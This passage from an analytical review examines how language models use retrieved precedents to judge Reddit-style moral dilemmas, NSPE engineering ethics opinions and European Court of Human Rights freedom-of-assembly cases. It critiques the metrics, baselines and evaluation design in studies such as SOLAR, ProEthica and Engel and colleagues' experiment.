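For the second system, the numerator is 110 × 720 − 60 × 110 = 72,600. The denominator is √(170 × 220 × 780 × 830), or about 155,600, which gives 0.47. (For the first system, the formula gives 0/0, which researchers count as 0 by convention.)

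The second system's scores almost match those of Boraske and Burns's system, yet it clears half of the people the forum blamed. Their system may have made a different mix of errors, since many mixes give the same two scores. But if the two verdicts had been equally common, 83% accuracy would have given a Matthews correlation of at least 0.66. The reported 0.469 therefore suggests that one verdict was much more common than the other in their test too.

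### What models can do without retrieved posts

A separate study, *Human-AI Moral Judgment Congruence on Real-World Scenarios* (2025), offers a rough substitute for the missing baseline. Li, Kang and De Bie gave 847 posts to five models, including Claude 4.0 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, without showing them any past cases. They chose posts with clear verdicts, and the poster was at fault in about half of them.

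Excluding ties, a majority of the models blamed 276 of the 431 posters the forum had blamed and cleared 344 of the 382 it had cleared. This gives an accuracy of 76%, which is lower than in Boraske and Burns' test, and a Matthews correlation of 0.55, which is higher.

The different mix of posts explains much of the gap in accuracy. If the five models made errors at the same rates on a collection in which 22% of posters were at fault, their accuracy would be about 84% and their correlation about 0.54, without using any precedents. The comparison favours these models, which were mostly newer than GPT-4o, voted as a group and were not tested on contested posts. Still, it shows that a system could reach 83% accuracy on this kind of task without retrieval, so that figure alone is poor evidence that retrieval works.

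In Li and colleagues' test, the majority of models cleared 36.0% of the posters whom the forum had blamed, but blamed only 9.9% of those whom it had cleared. Retrieved posts might correct this leniency by showing the model what the forum objects to. They might also reinforce it, because most of the stored verdicts clear the poster. If 78% of them do, and verdicts are unrelated to similarity, then 29% of five-post searches (0.78⁵) will return only verdicts that clear the poster, and the model will see no example of conduct that the forum considers wrong.

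### Choosing past cases for one user

In *Towards Characterizing Subjectivity of Individuals through Modeling Value Conflicts and Trade-offs*, Lee and Goldwasser (2025) present SOLAR, a system that uses a user's past comments to predict how that user would judge a new post, rather than predicting the forum's verdict. A past comment is therefore a precedent only in a loose sense, because it is evidence of what one person values and nobody else has a reason to follow it.

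Lee and Goldwasser chose the eight users who had commented most between 2014 and 2023, and collected 18,669 of their verdicts. These users found the poster's behaviour acceptable about two-thirds of the time. For each new post, SOLAR selects five items from the user's history, and GPT-4o uses them to predict "acceptable" or "unacceptable". They compared several ways of selecting the five items.

The simplest method is to find the user's comments on similar situations by comparing embeddings. This tends to match posts by topic, as it did when it put the wrong airport case first for Mara. Betti and colleagues had the same problem when they paired posts by men with posts by women. People who rated 100 of these pairs judged the two situations similar in 63% and dissimilar in 28%, and their ratings had no significant relation to how close the embeddings were. All the pairs were already fairly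 close, which makes a relation harder to detect, but a high similarity score clearly doesn't guarantee a comparable dilemma. Poor matches also distorted the results. Men received more blame than women in the dissimilar pairs, but not significantly more in the similar ones.

A second method looks for similar situations with opposite rulings. In Lee and Goldwasser's example, the new post is about a parent who won't pay for a daughter's wedding. The user's five closest past verdicts might all be "unacceptable". SOLAR then looks for a similar post that the same user judged "acceptable", such as one about a parent who refused to contribute because the daughter had cancelled a previous wedding. The contrast shows the model which circumstances might change this user's mind, which it needs to know to distinguish a case. HYPO similarly looked for the best cases for each party.

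This method matters most for users who nearly always give the same verdict. Two of the eight users judged the poster's behaviour unacceptable less than 8% of the time. If similarity and verdict were unrelated, five of their past comments retrieved for similarity would all give the verdict "acceptable" about two-thirds of the time.

The third method compares the values at stake. A language model lists the values that conflict in each post, then uses the user's comment to identify which one the user put first. The initial descriptions, such as "prioritizing girlfriend's plan to cook together", were too specific to be useful for matching, so Lee and Goldwasser grouped similar ones into 111 broader values, such as a partner's emotional needs. They also tried a fixed list of ten basic values from the psychologist Schwartz, including security, tradition and benevolence.

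Mara's conflict is between keeping a promise and looking after a relative. A search for that conflict could skip the post about the driver who slept in and return, for example, one about a cook who abandoned a friend's dinner party because a sister had been in a car crash, even though that post has almost no words in common with Mara's.

Value conflicts also give a reader some idea of why the system predicts a certain verdict. One user put "Boundary Awareness and Respect" ahead of "Social Dynamics and Cultural Expectations" in 90% of the posts where the two conflicted, and another did so in 45%. Lee and Goldwasser suggest that such preferences could help justify the predictions. However, a language model inferred the preferences, and nobody asked the eight users to check them. Even if the preferences were accurate, that wouldn't show that GPT-4o had relied on them.

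### How much of the gain comes from relevance

Lee and Goldwasser measure success with the macro F1 score. For a single verdict, F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R), which is high only if both are high. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for the two verdicts, so the rarer verdict counts as much as the common one. For the two lenient users, a model that always predicted "acceptable" would be 92% accurate, but would have a macro F1 of only about 48 out of 100.

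The table gives the scores from the April 2025 version. Each row describes the five items GPT-4o read. A post is controversial if fewer than 70% of the forum's users agreed on a verdict.

| Items shown to GPT-4o | All posts | Two lenient users | Controversial posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random comments by other users | 72.17 | 64.53 | 52.65 |
| Random comments by the same user | 74.99 | 73.26 | 55.40 |
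| Similar posts, with title and verdict only | 72.85 | 66.95 | 56.45 |
| Similar posts, with the user's comments | 76.78 | 72.89 | 55.66 |
| The same, with opposite rulings included | 77.43 | 74.44 | 57.45 |
| Match on Schwartz's ten values | 75.81 | 72.95 | 55.00 |
| Match on value conflicts | 78.06 | 73.10 | 60.63 |

The random comments provide the control that Chen and Zhang's experiment lacked. On all posts, the best method scores 5.89 points higher than using random comments from other users. Almost half of that gain, 2.82 points, comes from using the right person's comments, even on unrelated posts, presumably because GPT-4o can infer from them how strict the user generally is. Relevance accounts for the other 3 points or so. Switching to the user's comments on similar posts adds 1.79 points, and matching on value conflicts instead adds another 1.28.

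Lee and Goldwasser didn't test GPT-4o without examples, so it is harder to determine how much the model gains from merely having them. The score of 72.17 already includes any benefit from seeing what a comment and a verdict look like. Lee and Goldwasser suspect that the model judges the post for itself when the examples are irrelevant, and that this works because its opinion usually matches people's on uncontroversial posts. If they are right, most of the final score of 78.06 reflects GPT-4o's own moral judgment rather than the user's history.

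The experiment also does not test similar posts judged by other users. That test would be the closest to Boraske and Burns' system, which retrieves relevant posts judged by a crowd. SOLAR's results show how much relevance helps when the model already has the right person's comments, but it could help more or less when the rulings come from many people who disagree.

The text of the comments seems to matter more than similarity. When GPT-4o was given only the titles of similar posts and the user's verdicts on them, it scored 72.85, worse than with random comments by the same user. Adding the comments raised the score by 3.93 points, more than twice the gain from choosing similar posts over random ones. Unlike a bare verdict, a comment usually gives a reason that could apply to other situations. This is a point against case bases that store only a label for each case. On controversial posts,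 though, titles and verdicts did slightly better than comments.

For the two lenient users, choosing relevant examples did not improve the score. Using random comments by the same user scored 73.26, slightly higher than using similar posts or matched value conflicts. Only the method that included opposite rulings did better, at 74.44, which makes sense if the model otherwise rarely saw these users blame anyone.

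Several of these gaps are too small to be meaningful. On all posts, value conflicts and opposite rulings differ by only 0.63 points, which chance could easily produce in a test of about 5,600 verdicts. Lee and Goldwasser also call the improvement small. In the abstract of *SOLAR* (2025), the version published that November, they emphasize other benefits, reporting notable gains on controversial posts and for users with little data. Gains for users with little data would matter in practice, since the eight users in the April version had each left at least 1,782 verdicts, far more than most people would ever provide.

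### Posts that divide the forum

Every method did much worse on controversial posts, which made up about 45% of the test. The score for value conflicts fell from 78.06 on all posts to 60.63 on controversial ones, and the score for similar posts with comments fell from 76.78 to 55.66. Random guessing would score about 50. The gap between controversial and other posts is probably wider than these drops, because the scores for all posts include the controversial ones.

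In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Nozza and colleagues found the same pattern in a separate collection of 1,618 real dilemmas, where models reproduced human judgments only when people largely agreed. When people disagree about a post, a model can't do well by giving the most common opinion, so these posts are a fairer test of whether it is learning anything from a user's history.

Ordinary similarity barely helped on controversial posts, where the user's comments on similar situations scored 0.26 points more than the same user's random comments. Including opposite rulings raised the gain to 2.05 points, and matching on value conflicts raised it to 5.23. With about 2,500 controversial verdicts in the test, the 5.23-point gain is unlikely to be due to chance. The list of ten basic values did no better than random comments, perhaps because, as Lee and Goldwasser suggest, the categories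 are too abstract. A person may judge two quarrels differently even if both involve "benevolence."

The results don't show why using value conflicts works better. The search may find more comparable cases, or GPT-4o may benefit from reading a description of what the user cared about in each case. To find out, researchers could select cases by their value conflicts but show GPT-4o only the original comments.

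Lee and Goldwasser also trained a separate copy of RoBERTa, a much smaller language model from 2019, on each user's past verdicts. It scored 59.95 on controversial posts, less than a point below SOLAR and above every other retrieval method. But for the two lenient users, it scored only 49.35 on these posts, while SOLAR scored 64.15. These users blamed someone so rarely in the training data that RoBERTa did no better than guessing.

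## Finding relevant opinions of an engineering ethics board

A ruling by a professional ethics board, unlike a forum verdict, comes with reasons and often cites the board's own earlier opinions. In the United States, the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) has a Board of Ethical Review. According to NSPE, the board dates from 1954, has seven licensed members and has issued more than 650 opinions on how the society's code of ethics applies to specific circumstances. Anyone with a new problem has to find the few opinions that are relevant to it.

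SIROCCO, a program from the 1990s, was an early attempt to automate that search. McLaren and Ashley (1999), in *Case Representation, Acquisition, and Retrieval in SIROCCO*, wanted to help engineers and students analyse new cases by retrieving decided cases and the code provisions applied in them. They were interested in how an abstract principle, such as protecting the public, gains practical meaning when people apply it to particular facts. Users had to describe each case in a limited formal language, with a web tool to help them do so consistently. McLaren and Ashley also tested how much small variations in the description affected retrieval. Users had to decide the new case themselves. McLaren (2006), in *Computational Models of Ethical Reasoning*, describes the program as taking one dilemma and retrieving other cases and principles that might be relevant.

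ProEthica, by Christopher Rauch and Rosina Weber of Drexel University, builds on this work but has a language model write the formal descriptions. *Precedent-Based Professional Role Ethics for AI Decision Analysis* (Rauch, 2025) presented an early version, meant to assist professionals without replacing their judgment. It retrieves precedents for people to read and then follow or distinguish as they choose.

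### Nine components of a case

*ProEthica* (Rauch and Weber, 2026) divides each case into nine kinds of component. An ontology, a structured vocabulary that defines each kind and its relations to the others, limits what the language model can extract. The table shows what the system found in Case 24-2, a recent opinion about an engineer who used AI.

| Component | Meaning | Number found | Example |
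|---|---|---|---|
| Roles | Professional positions | 4 | Engineer |
| States | Circumstances of the case | 16 | Engineer lacks AI competence |
| Resources | Available knowledge, including code provisions | 29 | NSPE Code II.1.a |
| Principles | General values attached to a role | 18 | Hold paramount public safety |
| Obligations | Specific duties that follow from the principles | 18 | Verify AI-generated designs |
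| Constraints | Limits on what someone may do | 18 | Cannot certify beyond competence |
| Capabilities | What someone is able to do | 20 | Can hire specialists |
| Events | Occurrences that prompt actions | 3 | Client requests AI design |
| Actions | What the professionals do | 7 | Uses AI without verification |

The components form a rough chain of reasoning. An engineer's role brings general principles, which give rise to specific obligations. The states and resources describe the situation in which those obligations apply. Events then lead the engineer to act, within the limits of the capabilities and constraints.

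SIROCCO and HYPO relied on people to write such descriptions. A language model can write them for a whole archive, but ProEthica's components only sort features by kind, whereas HYPO's dimensions recorded which side a feature helped. "Uses AI without verification" plainly counts against the engineer, but "Engineer" and "Can hire specialists" don't favour either verdict by themselves. A reader would have to record which side each feature helps before applying Horty's test of whether a precedent settles a new case.

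### Case 24-2 and its extracted labels

In NSPE's Case 24-2, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, an environmental engineer called Engineer A has to prepare a report on a groundwater contaminant and design documents for changes to groundwater infrastructure, both for Client W. The mentor who used to check Engineer A's draft reports has retired, so Engineer A drafts the report with AI software and the designs with an unfamiliar AI drafting tool. Engineer A checks the report thoroughly, comparing key facts with journal articles, but gives the designs only a cursory review. Client W then finds that the designs have misaligned dimensions and lack safety features required by local regulations.

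The board answered three questions. It found the use of AI for the report partly ethical, because Engineer A was competent and had checked the text, and partly unethical, because Engineer A had given the client's private information to the AI software without permission and had left out technical citations. It found that using AI for the designs was not wrong in itself, but that Engineer A had failed to maintain "responsible charge", which means taking an active part in the engineering from start to finish. It also concluded that Engineer A had no duty to tell the client about the AI unless the contract required it.

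ProEthica extracts the components in three passes, and a user reviews the results of each one. The first pass covers roles, states and resources, and the user edited two definitions and approved one new category. The second covers principles, obligations, constraints and capabilities, and the user changed three definitions and approved two new categories. The third covers actions and events, along with their order and causes, and the user adjusted one causal chain. By then the system had 133 components according to the table, or 134 according to Rauch and Weber's text.

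The system then looked for conflicts, such as one between efficiency and competence. It listed six actions Engineer A took and five alternatives, including hiring a specialist, and labelled the overall pattern an "AI competence boundary violation". Finally, it built a timeline and compared the case with 23 similar precedents.

Some of the published labels don't match the opinion, even after the user's corrections. In one, Client W requests an AI design, but in the opinion Engineer A decided to use the software and the client objected to the result. Provision II.1.a of the code is also among the labels, though it appears in neither the board's discussion nor its list of references. The label "Engineer lacks AI competence" is easier to defend, since Engineer A had never used the drafting tool before, but the board wrote that Engineer A "is not incompetent" and blamed poor oversight of the designs.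 Rauch and Weber may have simplified the labels for a short demonstration paper. But checking well over a hundred plausible labels against a long opinion is tedious, and a reviewer could easily miss an error such as the invented request.

Such errors can spread beyond one case because the user's corrections also shape the vocabulary that ProEthica uses for other cases. Rauch (2026), *A case-based methodology for computational support of professional ethics evaluation*, is the dissertation that describes the full system, in which human review governs this shared vocabulary. A good correction should therefore improve later extractions, but a badly defined category could distort them.

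### Tracing a match to a component

*Component-Aware Case Retrieval for Professional Ethics with Ontology-Constrained LLM Extraction* (Rauch and Weber, 2027) embeds each component of a case separately to show which aspects of two cases are alike. A user can, for example, look for opinions that share the new case's principles but differ in the engineer's actions. The user can also trace a similarity score to the labels that produced it. SOLAR's search for value conflicts also compared cases by what was at stake, but it used only that aspect.

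The precedents the board cited in Case 24-2 show why this could be useful. In Case 90-6, the board ruled that engineers could ethically sign and seal documents made with computer-assisted drafting software, whether they prepared the documents themselves or directed others who did. In Case 98-3, an engineer bought a CD-ROM advertised as making the design of any construction project as easy as clicking a mouse, then offered design and construction services. The board ruled that this was unethical because the engineer had no experience in that work.

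Suppose a system compares Case 24-2 with these two opinions on three components and averages the scores. The scores below are invented, and a real system could weight the components differently. The label for Engineer A's state is "experienced engineer, unfamiliar tool" in the first pair of columns and "engineer lacks competence" in the second.

| | 90-6, "experienced" | 98-3, "experienced" | 90-6, "lacks competence" | 98-3, "lacks competence" |
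|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principles | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| States | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Actions | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Average | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.78 |

Changing one label moves the CD-ROM case from second place to first. If the system retrieved only the nearest case (k = 1), the reader would then see a ruling of "unethical" instead of "ethical". A reviewer couldn't tell why from the averages alone. With the separate scores, the reviewer can see that the states made the difference, compare the label with the facts and correct it. This is an advantage over searching with whole-text embeddings.

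However, the trace explains why an opinion ranked highly, and that reason may not justify following it. The similarity of two labels is calculated from their embeddings. "Engineer has relevant experience" and "engineer has no relevant experience" share nearly all their words, so their embeddings could be close even though the difference might decide the case. A user who reads the two labels will notice the difference, but a better precedent may already have been ranked too low for the user to see.

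### What 3 to 8 times the random rate means

Rauch and Weber tested retrieval on 119 of the board's cases. For each case, they checked whether the system could find the precedents that the board had cited. The methods that used components recovered cited precedents at 3 to 8 times the rate of random selection, and did better than embeddings of whole sections of the opinions. (The volume containing the study bears the date 2027, but the conference, ICCBR (2026), took place in August 2026.)

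The practical value of this result depends on the random rate. Suppose that an opinion cites three precedents, as Case 24-2 does, and that all three are among the other 118 cases. A random list of ten suggestions has a 10/118 chance of including any particular one of them, or about 8.5%. On average it would contain 3 × 10/118 = 0.25 cited precedents. If the reported multiples apply to a list of this length, a reader would get the following:

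| Method | Share of cited precedents found | Cited precedents in a list of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 8.5% | 0.25 |
| 3 times the random rate | 25% | 0.76 |
| 8 times the random rate | 68% | 2.03 |

At the top of the range, a reader who skimmed ten opinions would usually find two of the three precedents, which is much quicker than searching the archive by hand. At the bottom, the lists would contain fewer than one precedent on average, so at least 23% of the lists would contain none. Even the best lists would consist mostly of opinions that the board didn't cite.

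The multiple also depends on the length of the list. A perfect list of ten would contain all three precedents, which is 11.8 times the random rate, so a multiple of 8 is about two-thirds of the maximum. With 20 suggestions, even a perfect list would reach only 5.9 times the random rate. A system that gives a longer list can therefore find more of the precedents and still have a lower multiple.

The result also doesn't carry over directly to the full archive. Ten random picks from 649 other opinions would include a given precedent 1.5% of the time, and 8 times that rate is still only 12%. The multiple would probably be higher in a larger archive, since many of the added opinions would be easy to rule out, but measuring how much higher would require a separate test. A full archive would also contain opinions that a system shouldn't treat as current. NSPE warns in its *Board of Ethical Review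 Cases* that opinions from before 1980 are included for historical purposes and may no longer be valid because the code and the law have changed. Similarity scores don't account for that, so the system would have to filter or mark these opinions.

Random selection is an easy method to beat. Comparing ProEthica with section embeddings is more informative, because those also use the content of the opinions. It would also be useful to compare ProEthica with NSPE's database, which engineers can already search by subject, keyword, year and code provision. ProEthica's resources include code provisions, so some of its advantage may come from matching provision numbers, which needs no language model. Researchers could measure this by removing one component at a time and seeing how much the recovery rate falls.

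The test is also fair only if the search can't use the board's reasoning. In the demonstration, ProEthica worked from an opinion that included the board's discussion as well as the facts. That discussion names the precedents and the principles the board cites them for. An engineer with a new problem has only the facts, so a system that extracts components from the discussion would have an advantage in the test that it would lack in practice.

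### Whether the board's citations are a complete standard

The board's citations are a sensible place to start, because experts chose them while deciding real questions and had no part in designing the retrieval system. But a citation shows only that the board found an opinion useful. The board may have rejected an uncited opinion, forgotten it or never found it. Rauch and Weber describe the board's search for precedents as mostly manual, and they consider text search unlikely to find complex ethical relationships between cases. If they are right, some of ProEthica's apparent mistakes could be good precedents that the board overlooked, and the test would lower the system's score for finding them.

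Case 24-2 contains a likely example. One of the board's main criticisms was that Engineer A had put the client's private information into the AI software without permission. The board based this on a provision of the code and cited no earlier opinion about confidentiality. If ProEthica retrieved a case in which an engineer had shared a client's data without consent, a committee would probably want to read it, but the test would count it as a mistake.

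The board also cites cases for different reasons. It used Case 90-6 as background on new technology in engineering. It relied on Case 98-3 for the principle that technology must not replace engineering judgment, but distinguished that case on competence. It cited Case 83-3 for the narrower point that engineers must acknowledge significant contributions by others. A recovery score gives equal credit for finding any of these cases, so it can't show whether the system has found a case to follow, a case to distinguish or a case that matters for only one of several questions.

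The label "Engineer lacks AI competence" would probably bring Case 24-2 closer to the CD-ROM case, which would raise the recovery score because the board cited that case. But the board cited it partly to explain that Engineer A, unlike the earlier engineer, was competent. A mistaken description can therefore raise the score while leading the reader to the wrong comparison.

A better standard would be the judgments of several engineers who read the suggested opinions without knowing which ones the board had cited. They could grade each opinion's relevance to each question and say whether it supports a verdict or calls for a distinction. This would take much more work than counting citations, but even 20 cases would help show how many of the uncited suggestions are useful. The 23 precedents compared with Case 24-2 would be a natural place to start. The board cited only three opinions, so at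 least 20 of the 23 are uncited.

### Helpful analysis and sound verdicts

Rauch's dissertation reports a second study, in which people with engineering training judged each of the five views that ProEthica produces from a case to be helpful for analysing cases. This is evidence that the system's way of organising a case makes sense to people with relevant knowledge. A recovery score can't measure that, because a system could find every cited precedent and still present them too badly for anyone to use it.

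But people can find an analysis helpful without noticing that part of it is wrong. A clear timeline of Case 24-2 would help a reader follow the events even if it began with a request for an AI design that the client never made. Helpfulness ratings also don't measure whether the evaluators would have reached different conclusions without the tool. In Chen and Zhang's moderation study, picking out relevant past cases mostly didn't lead people to significantly better decisions of their own.

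Neither of the dissertation's two studies measured whether verdicts were sound. Rauch's 2025 paper reports that early tests showed better alignment with professional standards than a language model's ordinary output, but gives no figures. A direct test would give people or a model only the facts of a decided case and ask them the board's questions, with and without retrieved opinions. Case 24-2 would be a demanding test because neither of the two main precedents answers the question about the designs. Copying the ruling in Case 90-6 would clear Engineer A, while copying the one in Case 98-3 would condemn Engineer A for incompetence, when the board's actual reason was poor oversight. A test that scored only "ethical" or "unethical" would count the second answer as correct.

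Agreement with the board would still be an imperfect measure of soundness. In *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, a survey of programs for ethical decisions, Tolmeijer and colleagues (2020) point out that experts in ethics are sometimes deeply divided and that critics have questioned their expertise. They suggest that limiting a system to one field with its own rules can make it easier to build and test. Engineering has such rules, and the board has the authority to interpret them. Its opinions are therefore good evidence of what the code requires, but weaker evidence of what an engineer ought to do where the code is silent or mistaken.

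The board's reasoning is not always consistent either. In its discussion of Case 24-2, the board cited Case 83-3 and wrote that AI's contribution to the report and designs warranted disclosure under the code, but in its conclusion it found no professional or ethical obligation to disclose. A model that applied Case 83-3 as the board did in the discussion would tell Engineer A to inform the client, and anyone scoring the model against the conclusion would mark that answer wrong.

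## Retrieving case law for human rights judgments

The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg decides whether a state has violated the European Convention on Human Rights. Like the engineering board, it publishes its reasons, so researchers can compare both its verdicts and its reasons with a model's. In *Can Doctrine Harness Silicon Law Clerks?*, Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kruse (2026) made both comparisons in an experiment to find out whether legal doctrine, the tests and principles that a court has developed, can constrain a model that drafts judgments. All 13 test cases concern freedom of assembly, which Article 11 of the Convention protects along with freedom of association.

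### A summary of the case law

For each case, the models read a short summary of the facts that the Court's Registry, its administrative staff, had written before the judgment. In the sample summary, police in Türkiye used water cannons on demonstrators who had not declared their gathering and planned to make a press statement on a highway near the Iraqi border. The summary ends with the Court's questions to the parties, including whether any interference with the assembly was "prescribed by law and necessary".

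The models retrieved parts of the Court's own guide to its case law on Article 11, rather than the judgments themselves. The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 11 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2023), an earlier edition than the one used in the experiment, summarises leading, major and recent judgments and carries a note on its cover that it "does not bind the Court". A typical paragraph gives a principle and names the cases behind it, often without their facts, so the models' source was closer to a textbook than to a case base.

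An earlier system did retrieve past Strasbourg cases, though only their facts and outcomes. Santosh, Elganayni and colleagues (2024), in *Incorporating Precedents for Legal Judgement Prediction on European Court of Human Rights*, used small classifiers to predict which articles a state had violated. In their simplest method, the final probability of a violation is

p(final) = λ × p(classifier) + (1 − λ) × p(precedents),

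where p(precedents) depends on the outcomes of the nearest cases, and closer cases count for more. Suppose that λ is 0.7, the classifier's estimate is 0.4 and the precedents' is 0.8. The result is 0.28 + 0.24 = 0.52, so the precedents tip the verdict to "violation". They are partly binding, since they enter a fixed formula but share it with the classifier's own estimate. This raised the macro F1 score across ten articles from 64.2 to 66.8, and training the classifier to use precedents raised it to 69.1.

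### Six ways of supplying the law

Engel and colleagues compared six conditions. In the baseline, a model read only the sketch and relied on what it had learned in training.

The second condition added an outline of the four-stage legal test but no case law. A judge first asks whether Article 11 covers the event and whether the state interfered with it. The judge then asks whether the interference was justified, which requires a basis in law, a legitimate aim such as preventing disorder, and necessity in a democratic society. The last stage concerns consequences, such as compensation.

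The third condition retrieved passages by similarity. A program divided the guide into blocks of three paragraphs and ranked them against the sketch twice, once by embedding and once by shared keywords. It then scored each block 1/(60 + rank) in each list and added the two scores. A block ranked third in both lists, which scores 2/63 = 0.0317, therefore ranks above a block ranked first in one list and tenth in the other, which scores 1/61 + 1/70 = 0.0307. Another model reranked the best 30 blocks, and up to 20 of them went into the prompt.

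The fourth condition retrieved doctrine from a graph, a network of linked items. The graph was built around the four stages and 18 legal elements, such as "Prevention of Disorder". It linked these to legal questions, rulings and example situations that a language model had extracted from the guide. For each new case, a model chose three to seven starting points, and a program collected everything within five links of them. In the Turkish case, the starting points might include "Necessary in a Democratic Society", which leads to rulings on when police may disperse a crowd. A model then discarded irrelevant items and added summaries of the cited cases from its own memory rather than from the guide.

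The fifth condition put the similar passages and the graph material in one prompt under separate headings. The sixth merged them into an outline. GPT-5, an OpenAI model, first listed questions from the graph, then added quotations and citations from the passages, and finally marked which questions were likely to decide the case. It was told not to predict the answer. The model under test then wrote the judgment from this outline.

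### Verdicts and scores

The researchers tested six models in seven set-ups, since they ran GPT-5 at both low and high reasoning effort. They counted a verdict as accurate if it matched the Court's ruling of "violation" or "no violation".

They also gave each judgment an answer score from 0 to 1. Language models that could see the Court's judgment rated eight qualities, including legal accuracy, depth of analysis and use of precedent, and these ratings made up 85% of the score. The other 15% came from automatic measures of relevance, correctness and similarity to the Court's text. The table shows averages over the seven set-ups.

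| Condition | Accuracy | Gain over baseline | Answer score | Gain over baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 72.9% | | 0.636 | |
| Four-stage test | 74.9% | +2.0 points | 0.637 | +0.001 |
| Similar passages | 80.2% | +7.3 points | 0.679 | +0.043 |
| Graph | 87.2% | +14.3 points | 0.713 | +0.077 |
| Both, separate | 90.1% | +17.2 points | 0.713 | +0.076 |
| Both, merged | 95.6% | +22.7 points | 0.780 | +0.144 |

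All four retrieval conditions differed significantly from the baseline in accuracy, but the four-stage test did not. The significance tests accounted for the 4,914 observations being repeated ratings of the same 13 cases, but such corrections tend to overstate certainty with so few cases. In *The suing paradox*, Engel (2026) counts 691 published decisions on freedom of assembly, so the experiment covers less than 2% of them. The merged condition, which did best, was also not in the researchers' preregistered plan.

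Engel and colleagues emphasise a composite score, in which the quality of the retrieved text makes up a quarter of the score. Under their formula, the composite should equal the answer score when a model retrieves nothing. Yet the published baseline composite is 0.477, which is three-quarters of the baseline answer score of 0.636, as if the missing retrieval part had counted as zero. This exaggerates the benefit of retrieval. The merged condition gains 0.225 on the composite, compared with 0.144 on the answer score.

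The baseline accuracy of 73%, which the models reached from a short sketch, may be no better than always giving the same answer. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, tested GPT-5.4 on 22 of the Court's freedom of expression cases. It scored between 77% and 82%, but always answering "violation" would have scored 77%. Engel and colleagues don't report what that constant answer would have scored on their 13 cases.

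### Similar passages and imposed structure

The averages hide large differences between models. Converted into correct verdicts out of 13, the results are as follows. (The fractions presumably arise because repeated runs sometimes produced different verdicts.)

| Model | Baseline | Four-stage test | Similar passages | Graph | Both, separate | Both, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.3 | 10 | 13 | 11.3 | 13 | 11 |
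| GPT-4o | 10 | 10 | 13 | 12 | 13 | 13 |
| GPT-5, low effort | 10 | 8 | 8 | 11 | 11 | 13 |
| GPT-5, high effort | 11 | 12 | 7 | 11 | 10 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13 | 12 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9 | 11 | 13 | 12 | 13 | 13 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 5 | 5.1 | 6 | 9 | 9 | 11 |

Providing structure without case law barely helped. The models had probably learned the test already, and the questions at the end of the sketch would have prompted them to apply it. Similarly, Raina and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 included 96% of the expected steps without any guidance.

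Similar passages helped three models a great deal and made GPT-5 worse. At high effort, GPT-5 went from 11 correct verdicts to 7. Engel and colleagues suggest that retrieval makes up for weak reasoning and helps less when a model already reasons well, but this doesn't explain why Gemini 3 Pro, with the worst baseline, gained only one case. Some passages may have supported the wrong verdict. According to the guide, states have little freedom to restrict an assembly because of the views expressed there, but more freedom to punish people who deliberately block traffic. A demonstration on a highway could fall under either principle, and a similarity search may return both without indicating which should decide the case.

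The graph did better than similar passages on average, but structure was not the only reason. The graph also supplied rulings and examples, which a model had filtered and added to. Comparing the two conditions that used both kinds of material is a fairer test of structure. Merging the material into an outline, instead of leaving it in two separate parts, raised accuracy by 5.5 points and the answer score by 0.067.

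Some of that gain could come from GPT-5's help, since it wrote the outlines for every model. High-effort GPT-5 was the only set-up that wrote both the outline and the judgment. Its correct verdicts rose from 10 to 13, and its answer score rose from 0.767 to 0.855. An outline can therefore help even when a stronger model didn't write it, though GPT-5 also spent three extra rounds on each case.

### What the reasoning score rewards

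Comparing a model's reasons with a court's can show when the model has reached the right verdict for the wrong reason, as it would if it condemned Engineer A for incompetence. But a high score does not necessarily mean that the model understood the case. In the baseline, Gemini 3 Pro reached the right verdict in only five of the 13 cases, yet its answer score was 0.614, slightly higher than the 0.606 of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reached the right verdict in all 13.

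Citations raise the score, which explains part of the gain. Use of precedent and openness about sources make up 25% of the score, and the graders preferred references to specific paragraphs over vague ones. A model with the guide can copy such references instead of recalling them from memory. The merged outline also listed citations that had to appear in the judgment. Engel and colleagues found the largest improvements in these two qualities. A rise of about 0.58 on each (a little over two points on the graders' five-point scale) would account for the entire gain of 0.144, even if the legal analysis had not improved.

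The graders were also language models, mostly the same ones that wrote the judgments, and no person checked their ratings. Raina and colleagues did compare AI graders' ratings with those of people, using three senior law students. The AI graders' scores for thoroughness correlated only weakly with the students' average, at 0.16 to 0.33. But the students gave nearly everything a 4 or 5 and agreed on exact scores only slightly more often than chance would predict, so even a good grader could not have matched them closely.

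Their results also suggest that better reasons don't necessarily lead to more accurate verdicts. When GPT-5.4 received an expert's description of the legal steps, the students' average rating for thoroughness rose from 3.95 to 4.45 out of 5, but accuracy did not improve. Across the rated judgments, the correlation between thoroughness and a correct verdict was just 0.08. In the baseline, judgments with higher composite scores were more often correct, but this link disappeared and may even have reversed when the model received similar passages, alone or with the graph material.

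### Judgments the models may have seen

The Court publishes its judgments online, so a model's training data may contain the answers. Engel and colleagues chose cases that they describe as later than the training data of DeepSeek-R1 (July 2023) and GPT-4o (October 2023). The other models' training data may include some or all of the judgments.

The dates leave some doubt about whether the models were trained before the test cases were decided. The sample sketch matches the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Geylani and Others v. Türkiye* of 12 September 2023, which is before GPT-4o's cut-off. It may have served only as an illustration, since the researchers don't list it as one of the 13. An earlier draft by Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kruse, *The Judicial Mind of Large Language Models*, also counted Gemini 2.5 Flash among the models trained before the test cases, but the final version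 gives that model's cut-off as January 2025.

Engel and colleagues argue that the gains from retrieval must be real, because a model that had simply memorised the answers would do equally well in every condition. But a model with partial memory of a case might fail to recognise it from the sketch alone, then recall it after reading about related rulings.

Retrieval could also give the answers to a model that was not trained on them. The experiment uses a 2025 edition of the guide, which regularly includes recent judgments, so it may discuss some of the test cases. The researchers describe no step for removing such passages. The merged condition has a further problem, because GPT-5's training data runs to September 2024. If that data includes a case's outcome, GPT-5's outline could emphasize the questions that decided the case, even without predicting a verdict.

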